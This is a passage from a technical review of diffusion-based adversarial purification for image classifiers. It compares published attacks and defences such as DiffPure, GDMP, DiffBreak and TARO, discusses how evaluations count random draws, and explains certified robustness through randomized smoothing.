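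The perturbation thus shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations along the perturbation's direction. Checking whether the total is above or below 11,650 would distinguish the attacked image from the clean one with an error rate below one in a million. The table repeats the calculation at other noise levels.

| Noise level t* | Contrast kept | Perturbation on each value | Perturbation along its own direction |
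|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.36 standard deviations | 20 standard deviations |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.02 | 1.0 |

For one image and its attacked copy, the KL divergence is half the square of the figure in the last column. It is about 52 at t* = 0.1 and does not fall to 0.5 until t* = 0.5, when just over a quarter of the contrast is left. The theorem is correct, but it does not guarantee that the divergence is small when denoising begins. It also applies to almost any two distributions, so noise brings pictures of cats closer to pictures of dogs too.

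Larger images make the problem worse. With the same schedule at t* = 0.15, a perturbation of 4/255 shifts an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values by about 23 standard deviations of the added noise.

However, denoising may still remove a perturbation that stands out from the noise. In the example of a line in the plane, the ideal denoiser removed every shift off the line at every noise level. So if DiffPure removes perturbations, it does so mainly because of what the model has learned about natural images. Consistent with this, *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports that DiffPure became more robust without its initial noise, although the denoising steps still added noise.

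### Choosing the noise level

More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture, as with the ideal denoiser for Gaussian data, and the same formula applies with σ² = (1 − α)/α. In a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.1, purification keeps about 25% of the attacker's shift at t* = 0.05 and about 8% at t* = 0.1.

Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, increasing t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under BPDA with EOT from 77.4% to 81.4%. The best t* also depends on the task. To detect glasses in large photographs of faces, they used t* = 0.5 and still had 93.8% clean accuracy, presumably because glasses are large enough to survive heavy noise.

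A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can lie from the clean image x. If δ is the perturbation and γ is half the integral of β up to t*, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C_s

C depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability, and C_s is an upper bound on the size of the network's score. The theorem's bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, so it cannot show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with 99% probability, the middle term alone is about eight times the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. The theorem does explain why the purified image can end up further from the original when more noise is added, since the last two terms grow with t*.

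The purified image may also belong to the wrong class, which *NADD* calls purification error. In the earlier example, where the only two natural images are the numbers 1 and −1, an ideal diffusion purifier picks one at random, according to how probable each is given the noisy input. Even without an attack, it turns a 1 into a −1 in about 0.25% of draws at t* = 0.1 and in 46% at t* = 0.5. Real classes can withstand more noise because they differ in many pixels, but enough noise causes the same errors.

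*DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate noise level gave the best robust accuracy. It suggests that short denoising runs are vulnerable because attackers can compute their gradients more easily. The sensitivity to t* may partly come from the schedule. In *Purify++* (2023), a different schedule gave similar robustness at nearly all noise levels, although that test used only handwritten digits. Other purifiers adapt the noise to the image. For example, *MANI-Pure* (2025) weights the noise according to the image's frequencies.

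### Steering the output towards the input

In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to remove more of the perturbation while keeping the content of the picture. Their purifier, GDMP, uses the attacked image as a guide because it is still close to the clean one. At each denoising step, GDMP adds noise to a copy of the attacked image to match the noise level of the current image, then moves the current image slightly towards that copy.

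If the pull is too strong, it restores the perturbation. Wang and colleagues therefore vary its strength with the noise:

s_t = a · 3√(1 − α(t)) / (b · √α(t))

Here b is the perturbation budget and a is a constant chosen by experiment. The pull is strong when noise covers most of the perturbation, and weakens as the image becomes cleaner. With the standard schedule, it is about six times as strong with 50 steps left as with five.

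GDMP also replaces one long purification with several short ones, such as two passes of 50 steps each on a 1,000-step schedule. Each pass can remove some of the adversarial perturbation left by the last, although Wang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after too many passes. *LoRID* (2024) shows theoretically that several short passes can cause less purification error than one long pass with the same total number of steps.

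On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reported 93.5% clean accuracy, and 90.1% under PGD at 8/255 when the attacker did not know about the purifier. Without guidance, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 88.7%. Accuracy under BPDA with EOT was 79.6%.

Guidance barely helped in a stronger test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, ran PGD through the whole system, averaging over ten draws at each of 20 steps. Robust accuracy was 41.0% with guidance based on squared error and 40.8% with none. Guidance based on structural similarity lowered it to 38.2%. A likely reason, given in *MimicDiffusion* (2023), is that the guide image contains the perturbation, so guidance brings part of it back.

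Liu and colleagues also tested a single DiffPure-style pass at t* = 0.1, using the same type of diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 47.3%, higher than GDMP's, but its clean accuracy was 85.9%, lower than GDMP's 91.8%. GDMP's short passes therefore seem to preserve more of the picture but also leave more of the attack.

### Projection or randomness?

Many papers, such as *NAPPure* (2025), still explain diffusion purifiers as projecting images onto the data manifold. But these purifiers are also highly random, and this alone could make them hard to attack.

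Nie and colleagues had already found evidence that randomness helps purifiers resist attack. When they made the denoising deterministic, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would use. Some of these numbers set the initial noise, and the rest set the fresh noise added during denoising. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

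| Random numbers known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Initial noise | 45.4% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

The classifier had 0% accuracy without a purifier, so denoising still gave some protection when the attacker knew all the random numbers. But about two-thirds of the robust accuracy depended on keeping those numbers secret. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers resist attack mainly because randomness keeps the attacker from finding the most effective direction.

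They also examined how quickly the loss rises as an image moves in different directions. With the random numbers fixed and known, the loss rose steeply in the direction the attacker chose, but much less in the direction found by averaging over random draws. An adversarially trained classifier tends to have a loss that changes slowly in every direction.

In another test, the attacker knew 128 possible sets of random numbers and used the average gradient over all of them. This attack still raised the loss much less than one fitted to a single known set.

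The 16.8% does not estimate how the defence would perform in use, because a sound implementation draws new random numbers for every image. An attacker who cannot predict the draw has to find a perturbation that works on average across draws. If an attack fails, the protection is real only if no strong perturbation of this kind exists. The attack may instead have used too few draws or steps to find one, in which case the randomness only masked the gradient. Liu and colleagues found that averaging over more draws lowered accuracy further, though by less each time, so some of the apparent robustness came from a limited attack.

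Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how purification changes attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average distance between attacked images and their clean originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. A measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The purifier therefore does not usually restore the original image.

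Most of this movement came from the purifier's randomness. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same clean image many times, the results lay about 3.28 from their average. Changing the random numbers produced about 170 times as much variance in the output as changing the input within the range of a small attack.

The result was different when the random numbers were fixed and many slightly different copies of an image were purified. The copies started about 1.0 from their centre and ended about 0.24 from it. So the purifier moved nearby inputs to almost the same output, although that output was some distance from the original image. Purifiers that compressed the inputs more also had higher robust accuracy when the random numbers were fixed.

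This supports a weaker version of the projection account. Yuezhang and Wei's analysis suggests that the purifier shrinks differences that lead off the manifold and mostly preserves those along it, as the ideal denoiser did in the plane. The random numbers then largely determine which nearby natural-looking image the purifier produces. That image can keep the right label without matching the original pixel by pixel.

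If denoising and randomness contribute separately, researchers should be able to improve one without changing the other. Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model further on adversarial perturbations whose values they had reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. Robust accuracy rose from 47.3% to 51.5%, and also rose when the attacker knew the random numbers. The same amount of extra training on clean images gave no improvement, so the gain came from learning to remove perturbations.

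### What happens to the perturbation

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examined individual pixels in purified ImageNet-style photographs. Its method adds or subtracts 16/255 at random from every value in an image, repeats this five times, and averages ten purifier runs for each version. It then compares each average with the average output for the unchanged image, and sorts every location into one of three groups:

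- Purified locations change by no more than 2/255 in all five tests.
- Smooth locations always change in the same direction, whether the input value went up or down.
- Sensitive locations make up the rest, and an attacker may be able to use them.

Few locations counted as purified, and many as smooth. The paper concludes that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation, and mostly smooth or redirect it. This fits Yuezhang and Wei's finding that inputs converge on an output other than the original.

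The measurement has two weaknesses. It used random changes, whereas an attacker would choose changes that survive purification. It also compared all five versions with the same baseline, which is random for a diffusion purifier. Even if the input had no effect, all five differences would have the same sign a third of the time by chance. The 2/255 threshold excludes some of these cases, but the method may still overstate how much of the image is smooth.

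The paper also explains why BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers. BPDA usually approximates a purifier with the identity function, but diffusion purifiers are far from the identity. An attacker using this approximation would waste much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier erases, such as shifts off the line in the plane example.

An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Its attacks used a low-compute diffusion purifier with three denoising steps as a substitute for other purifiers, and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The resulting images fooled a classifier behind DiffPure 15.8% of the time when the attack treated the substitute's gradient as the identity, and 63.6% of the time when it used the real gradient.

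The second result also shows that randomness gives only limited protection. The attacker had no access to DiffPure or its random numbers, and averaged over only five draws of the substitute. Some perturbations therefore work across many draws, and even across different purifiers.

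## What survives when the attacker optimises through a diffusion purifier?

Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Later tests of the same purifier, with the same dataset and budget, gave figures from about 50% down to 17%. Attackers had found better ways to compute gradients, and testers had begun requiring each defended image to be classified correctly over more random draws.

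### Getting a gradient through a hundred steps

An adaptive white-box attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each pixel of the attacked image, and that gradient has to pass back through the whole purifier. *DiffAttack* explains that this is hard because each denoising step calls a network with tens of layers, so a full purification amounts to thousands of layers, over which the gradient can shrink towards zero or grow out of control. If each of 100 steps shrank it by 5%, only about 0.6% would be left.

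Memory is a more immediate limit, because ordinary backpropagation stores the output of every layer at every denoising step. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB, while DiffPure uses 100 on CIFAR-10. The purifier is also random, so the attacker has to repeat the whole calculation for many draws and average the results.

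Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. The gradient would be exact if the solver took infinitely small steps. Real solvers take finite steps, so it can differ from the gradient of the computation the purifier ran.

Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process, a shorter version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. At t* = 0.1, for example, the surrogate might take ten large steps instead of 100 small ones, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. The attacker optimises the image against the surrogate and then submits it to the full purifier.

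*DiffAttack* instead computes the gradient of the full purifier, by doing part of the work twice:

1. Run the purifier forwards, and store only the image that each step produces.
2. Rerun the last step from its stored input, this time keeping the output of every layer.
3. Backpropagate the loss through that one step, then delete the layer outputs.
4. Do the same for the step before it, and continue back to the attacked image.

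Memory now has to hold the layer outputs of only one step at a time, but this method requires one extra forward pass. *DiffAttack* used the method on purifications of up to 1,000 steps, whereas ordinary backpropagation could not reach 30 steps in the same test.

### From 74% to 47%

Lee and Kim attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images using PGD with EOT, with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and a perturbation budget of 8/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint gradient and 46.8% when it used the surrogate gradient, with the same purifier and classifier.

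Other purifiers lost even more when Lee and Kim replaced the BPDA approximation with a gradient computed through the purifier.

| Purifier | Earlier gradient | Robust accuracy | With a gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DISCO, Ho and Vasconcelos's purifier, uses no random noise, and attacks that use the exact gradient defeat it completely, as they did the guided denoiser in 2018.

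Tests with BPDA also failed to show that guidance makes GDMP less robust. Under BPDA, GDMP's accuracy was between 74% and 76% with either type of guidance or with none. Under the surrogate attack, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% with guidance based on squared error, and 6.9% with guidance based on structural similarity. Liu and colleagues later found smaller differences, but guidance gave almost no protection in their tests either.

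The choice of attack also mattered. AutoAttack is usually stronger than plain PGD, but DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy against it, compared with 46.8% against PGD with EOT. One possible reason is that an attack may stop working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. With a random purifier, that error could come from a single unlucky draw, and the next draw may well give the right label. *DiffAttack* avoids this by continuing to optimise images that the classifier has already mislabelled.

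*DiffAttack* also adds a loss term that pushes apart the two images at each noise level, one from when the purifier adds noise and one from when it removes it. This gives the attacker gradients from the middle of the process, which pass back through fewer layers than gradients from the end. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. On ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50, accuracy was 28.1% under *DiffAttack*, compared with 40.9% under an attack using the adjoint method.

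The extra term probably contributed little to the CIFAR-10 result. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with their own exact gradients and without the extra term, and measured 48.1% after only ten steps, though each step used 128 draws. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) gives 46% for an attack with EOT. Several groups using different methods have therefore measured nearly the same figure when the test purifies each finished image once.

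### When the exact gradient is wrong

Recomputation gives the right gradient only if the second run of each step matches the first. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues report that the two runs often differed in earlier code. For example, a common software library and the recomputation code stored the time t in different number formats. The rounding differences were tiny at each step but built up over the run. On one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual noise level, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

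In a guided purifier, the attacked image affects the output by two routes, because it is both the starting input and the guide at every later step. Earlier attacks computed gradients through only the first route. The guidance itself usually uses a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software discards by default.

MimicDiffusion is the extreme case. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide, so an attack that ignores the guide gets no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and measured 25.8% when the system took a majority vote over 128 draws, and 2.7% when a single wrong draw counted as a failure.

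For DiffPure, the evidence that faulty gradients inflated earlier results is weaker. Kassis and colleagues compare their 48.1% with the 62.1% that Liu and colleagues measured using AutoAttack, and attribute the difference to errors in the older code. But Liu and colleagues got 47.3% with PGD on a similar purifier. Much of the difference may therefore come from how well AutoAttack handles randomness, or from the number of draws.

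The surrogate is also nearly as good as the exact gradient against DiffPure. With a majority vote over ten draws, the surrogate lowered accuracy to 43.8% and the exact gradient lowered it to 39.5%, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

### One draw, ten draws or a vote

An attacked image has some probability of getting a wrong label each time a random purifier runs on it. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image only once underestimates the danger from an attacker who can resubmit it. They proposed purifying each image several times and counting the attack as successful if any run leads to a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues added a version in which the defender takes a majority vote.

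These rules can give very different figures for the same purifier. Suppose an attacker has prepared three images that get a wrong label in 5%, 30% and 70% of draws, and that the attacker needs at least six wrong labels out of ten to win a vote. The table shows how often the defence holds.

| Chance of a wrong label per draw | One draw | All ten draws correct | Vote over ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
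| 5% | 95% | 60% | Almost 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 2.8% | 95% |
| 70% | 30% | Almost 0% | 15% |
| Average | 65% | 21% | 70% |

The purifier and the images are the same in every column, but robust accuracy could be 21%, 65% or 70% depending on how the draws are scored. Requiring all ten draws to be correct lowers accuracy even when each draw has only a small chance of error, because those chances add up. A vote across the draws makes an error less likely when that chance is small and more likely when it is large.

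The right column depends on the deployment. A single draw fits a system that purifies each image once and gives the attacker only one attempt. The ten-draw rule fits a login page that checks a photograph and locks the account after ten failures. Spam and phishing filters are harder to protect because a sender can resubmit the same image indefinitely, so even ten draws may be too few.

Voting suits a defender who is willing to run the purifier several times for every image. An attacker can still benefit from resubmitting an image, because each vote uses new random numbers. In the example, the image with a 30% chance of error has a 4.7% chance of being misclassified in any one vote, and a 38% chance of being misclassified in at least one of ten. The image with a 5% chance of error would still almost never be misclassified. Voting therefore works well when the attack has raised the chance of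 error only slightly, but badly when it has brought that chance close to one half.

### How far accuracy falls under the stricter rules

Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with exact gradients for up to 100 steps on 256 images from each dataset. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each check used ten draws for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Both CIFAR-10 results are for a WideResNet-70-16.

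| Purifier | Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy, one draw | No wrong draw | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, DeiT-S | 73.6% | 21.1% | 32.8% |
| GDMP | ImageNet, DeiT-S | 69.1% | 20.7% | 32.8% |

With 256 images, sampling error alone is about five or six percentage points either way, so small differences between rows mean little.

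The 17.2% comes from a harsher test than "the worst of ten draws" suggests. The attack checked ten new draws at every step and stopped as soon as one was misclassified, so an image had to survive up to 1,000 draws. An image with a 0.5% chance of error per draw has a 95% chance of surviving ten draws, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000. Even some unattacked images would probably fail this test. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy with a single draw, so their results do not separate the attack's effect from the purifier's own unreliability.

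However, when Kassis and colleagues increased the draws at each step to 128, 17.6% of images never got a wrong label in up to 12,800 draws, which is no lower than the figure with ten draws. DiffPure therefore seems to protect about one image in six almost completely against this attack.

More draws also made the vote more reliable. DiffPure's accuracy rose from 39.5% with ten votes to 47.7% with 128, and GDMP's rose from 16.8% to 32.8%, even though the attacker also averaged over 128 draws instead of ten.

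*DiffHammer* reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.7% under the any-wrong-draw rule, compared with 36.9% for an ordinary attack in the same tests. The attack concentrates on draws that are already vulnerable, on the theory that resistant draws contribute misleading gradients. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with their own gradient code and concluded that it offers no advantage.

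Their figures partly support this. Against GDMP with a majority vote, *DiffHammer* left accuracy at 25.4%, while the ordinary attack lowered it to 16.8%. But against DiffPure under the any-wrong-draw rule, *DiffHammer* lowered accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute this advantage to chance, although it amounts to 18 images out of 256. Both results may be real, because concentrating on vulnerable draws is better suited to producing one wrong label than to winning a majority.

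### Does the theorem explain the failure?

The theorem by Kassis and colleagues, that an attack through the purifier steers the whole denoising process, has a short proof. It starts from Q(x), the probability that the system gives a purified copy of x the wrong label. If u stands for an image that the purifier might return, then

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | u) p(u | x) du

The attacker differentiates this with respect to x. The classifier's term, P(wrong | u), depends only on u, so the gradient falls on the purifier's term alone:

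∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong | u) ∇p(u | x) du

From this, Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack works by changing the purifier's output distribution, and so targets the diffusion model and not the classifier. They then write the same gradient as an average over the purifier's random numbers r:

∇Q(x) = E[ ∇P(wrong | g(x, r)) ]

This average is what EOT estimates, and the estimate improves with more draws.

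The two formulas for the gradient are equal, but the second applies the chain rule and so includes the classifier's own gradient. The attack therefore appears to target either the purifier or the classifier, depending on which formula one reads.

The argument also works for a purifier that contains no network, such as one where g only adds Gaussian noise to the image. Then p(u | x) is a Gaussian centred on x, and the same steps show that the attack works by changing the purifier's output distribution. But this purifier has no learned weaknesses to exploit, so the attack just moves the image to a region where the classifier makes more mistakes.

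The theorem proves that averaging gradients through a random purifier gives attackers a useful direction, which some defenders had assumed they could not get. It doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed, so the case against diffusion purifiers depends on the measurements.

### An attack without a fixed budget

Majority voting leaves DiffPure with some accuracy against small changes to individual pixels. Kassis and colleagues therefore tried changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. DiffPure adds noise independently to each pixel, and they argue that this noise masks smooth changes less well.

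DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet, with a majority vote over eight draws, fell to 0% for all three classifiers tested. On CIFAR-10, with 128 draws, it fell to 2.7% for one classifier and 3.1% for another. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.4% on either dataset.

These figures are not comparable with results at 8/255 or 4/255, because the attack limits LPIPS rather than the change to each pixel. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. An image within the LPIPS limit may lie far outside an l-infinity budget. Kassis and colleagues took their LPIPS threshold from earlier work and did not run a study with human viewers.

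This attack breaks adversarial training as well as purifiers. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under the attack was 0.8%. The result shows that neither defence protects against changes that are large but hard to notice, though it gives little evidence about which is better.

### Repairs since 2025

Defenders have responded by changing how they train the diffusion model, how much noise it uses and how it restores the image. The attacks used to test these changes vary widely in strength, so the accuracies in the table are not directly comparable.

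| Defence | Dataset and budget | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | BPDA with EOT | 70.5% |
| Adversarially guided diffusion | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EOT | 64.1% |
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 44.2% |
| TARO, two noise levels | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD with EOT, approximate gradient | 88.3% |
| TARO, two noise levels | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack with EOT, full process | 71.1% |

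The first two rows come from the comparison tables in *TARO*. ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) is a purifier that Li, Sun and colleagues presented in 2025. Its 70.5% is hard to interpret because BPDA is a weak test of diffusion purifiers. DiffPure scored 81.4% under BPDA in the same table. Lin, Tao and colleagues' adversarially guided diffusion model was tested against a better attack and scored 64.1%, compared with 51.3% for DiffPure.

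*NADD* argues that earlier purifiers used too little noise. Its method adds more noise before denoising and again during it, with a correction that keeps the result close to the original image. Its accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack is 44.2%, about two percentage points above the previous record. However, AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure.

*TARO*, from May 2026, answers *DiffBreak* directly. Instead of adding noise once and removing it, TARO repeatedly adjusts the attacked image. At each step it asks the same diffusion model for clean estimates at a low and a high noise level. The estimate u_high is smooth and contains less of the attack, while u_low preserves more detail. TARO then moves the image towards

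u_high + γ · (u_low − u_high)

A γ between 0 and 1 blends the two estimates. The best value against l-infinity attacks was 1.5, which goes beyond the low-noise estimate and exaggerates the detail the high-noise estimate had lost.

TARO's main result, 88.3% accuracy, was measured against an attack that computes gradients using a one-step approximation of the long purification. When the attack used the full process, accuracy dropped to 71.1% on 128 images. A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations did better overall, with 86.9% against the approximate attack and 87.5% against the full one. *TARO* reports 90.1% for this variant under the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, where DiffPure had 0%.

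If these figures hold, TARO is the strongest purifier so far by a wide margin. There are several reasons to suspect that the attacks were too weak:

- The basic version kept 88.3% accuracy at 8/255, but only 69.2% against an l2 budget of 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by only about 2.3/255. An effective search within 8/255 should have found many of the same perturbations.
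- The low-frequency attack has no limit on pixel changes, yet it did less damage to the stronger variant than PGD at 8/255. It lowered accuracy only about 2.5 percentage points below the clean figure of 92.6%. That test used 64 images.
- Score-Opt, an older purifier that also adjusts the image step by step, kept 65.0% under PGD with approximate gradients but 74.2% under the supposedly stricter AutoAttack test.

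*TARO* checks one common cause of false robustness. During its own optimisation, the purifier treats the target image as a constant, which could block the attacker's gradient. Removing that step lowered accuracy only from 88.3% to 86.5%. But the check still used the one-step approximation, so a better gradient might lower accuracy further.

### Purifiers against adversarially trained classifiers

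Adversarial training is the natural standard for comparison. Lee and Kim tested both kinds of defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the table gives each defence's accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, whichever is lower. The table also includes stricter results from Kassis and colleagues. All the classifiers are WideResNet-70-16.

| Defence | How the test counts draws | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
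|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No randomness | 88.8% | 66.1% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | Ten runs combined | 90.5% | 56.9% |
| DiffPure | One draw | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| DiffPure | Majority of 128 | 92.2% | 47.7% |
| DiffPure | Majority of ten | 91.0% | 39.5% |
| DiffPure | No wrong draw in ten | 89.1% | 17.2% |

Lee and Kim's own purifier cleans each image eight times, using more noise in the later rounds. It improved on DiffPure but remained about nine percentage points behind adversarial training. An adversarially trained classifier also gives the same answer every time for a given image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. Its 66.1% accuracy therefore applies under all three ways of counting draws, while DiffPure's depends heavily on which one fits the deployment.

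Purifiers looked better on ImageNet. At 4/255 with a ResNet-50, Lee and Kim measured 42.2% accuracy under attack for their purifier and 39.1% for the best of three adversarially trained networks. Their purifier also had higher clean accuracy, 70.7% against 63.9%. But they attacked the purifiers with only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Their attack left DiffPure with 38.7% accuracy, whereas *DiffAttack* lowered the same purifier and classifier to 28.1%, so a stronger attack could easily remove the three-point lead of Lee and Kim's purifier.

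On CIFAR-10, putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under PGD from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robustness, but their attack used the adjoint gradient.

The adversarially trained networks in these tests date from 2019 to 2022, and the main comparison in *TARO* still uses networks from that period. Two of its figures for these networks match Lee and Kim's to the second decimal place, so they probably come from earlier work rather than new attacks. Any progress in adversarial training since 2022 would widen its lead over purification on CIFAR-10 and make purification's lead on ImageNet even less certain.

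## Can a denoiser give a guarantee that no attack can break?

Testing a defence with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, returns the most common label, and calculates a distance within which no perturbation can change that label. The proof holds for any classifier. The denoiser lets an ordinary classifier recognise the noisy copies.

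### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. If f gives the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g returns the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance

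R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, Cohen and colleagues treat all the other labels as a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies get the top label. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius R is about 0.64. If 99% of copies got the top label, R would be 1.16. Raising σ increases the radius for a given percentage, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, so fewer of them get the top label.

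### Why knowing the defence does not help

The noisy copies of x are centred on x, and a perturbation δ moves their centre to x + δ. The proof bounds how many votes the top label could lose as a result, using only its share of the votes before the move, p_A.

The label loses most if f assigns it to everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards that boundary. Noise along any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, the top label's share of the votes is

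Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The top label's guaranteed share of the votes stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius in the two-class formula. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.32 leaves the top label with at least 74% of the votes, and one of length 0.64 could reduce its share to 50%.

The proof covers the worst perturbation and the worst classifier, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the weights or exact gradients. The classifier f can also be random, so it can include a purifier that draws its own noise. Cohen and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that any longer perturbation would fool some classifier with the same vote shares.

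The theorem applies to DiffPure if the defender takes a majority vote over random draws. At t* = 0.1, DiffPure's first step amounts to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale and then reducing the contrast. If 90% of draws gave the right label, the guaranteed radius would be 0.22. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, which is far outside that radius, so the attacks that defeated DiffPure with changes of up to 8/255 do not contradict the theorem.

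### How many copies does a certificate need?

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the top label from 100 noisy copies of the image, then classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label. From the count they calculate a lower confidence limit for p_A, which keeps the chance of certifying too large a radius to at most 0.1%. For example, if 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the label, the limit is about 0.89, and the radius is 0.61 instead of the 0.64 that p_A = 0.9 would give.

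Certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took 110 seconds with a ResNet-50. Later papers that add a diffusion model mostly use 10,000 copies per ImageNet image and 100,000 per CIFAR-10 image.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only about 3.8σ with 100,000.

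Labelling an image without certifying it takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the system abstain often by using a perturbation just inside the radius to bring the vote close to a tie. The defender also has to keep the noise unpredictable, because attackers who knew the exact noise could look for an image that the system mislabels with it.

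### What the denoiser adds

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least r. An ordinary classifier does badly on this measure because it has never seen images with so much noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images and reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0.

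*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the two together serve as f in the theorem. Without the denoiser, a ready-made ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5 and 0% at 1.0. With it, these rose to 33% and 14%.

They trained the denoiser so that the classifier would label a denoised image the same as the clean one, much as Liao and colleagues did with their guided denoiser. On CIFAR-10, this worked better than minimising the squared error in the pixels. It also worked without access to the classifier's weights. In that case they trained the denoiser with substitute classifiers and reached a certified accuracy of 31% at a radius of 0.5. They used this version to protect four commercial image-recognition services.

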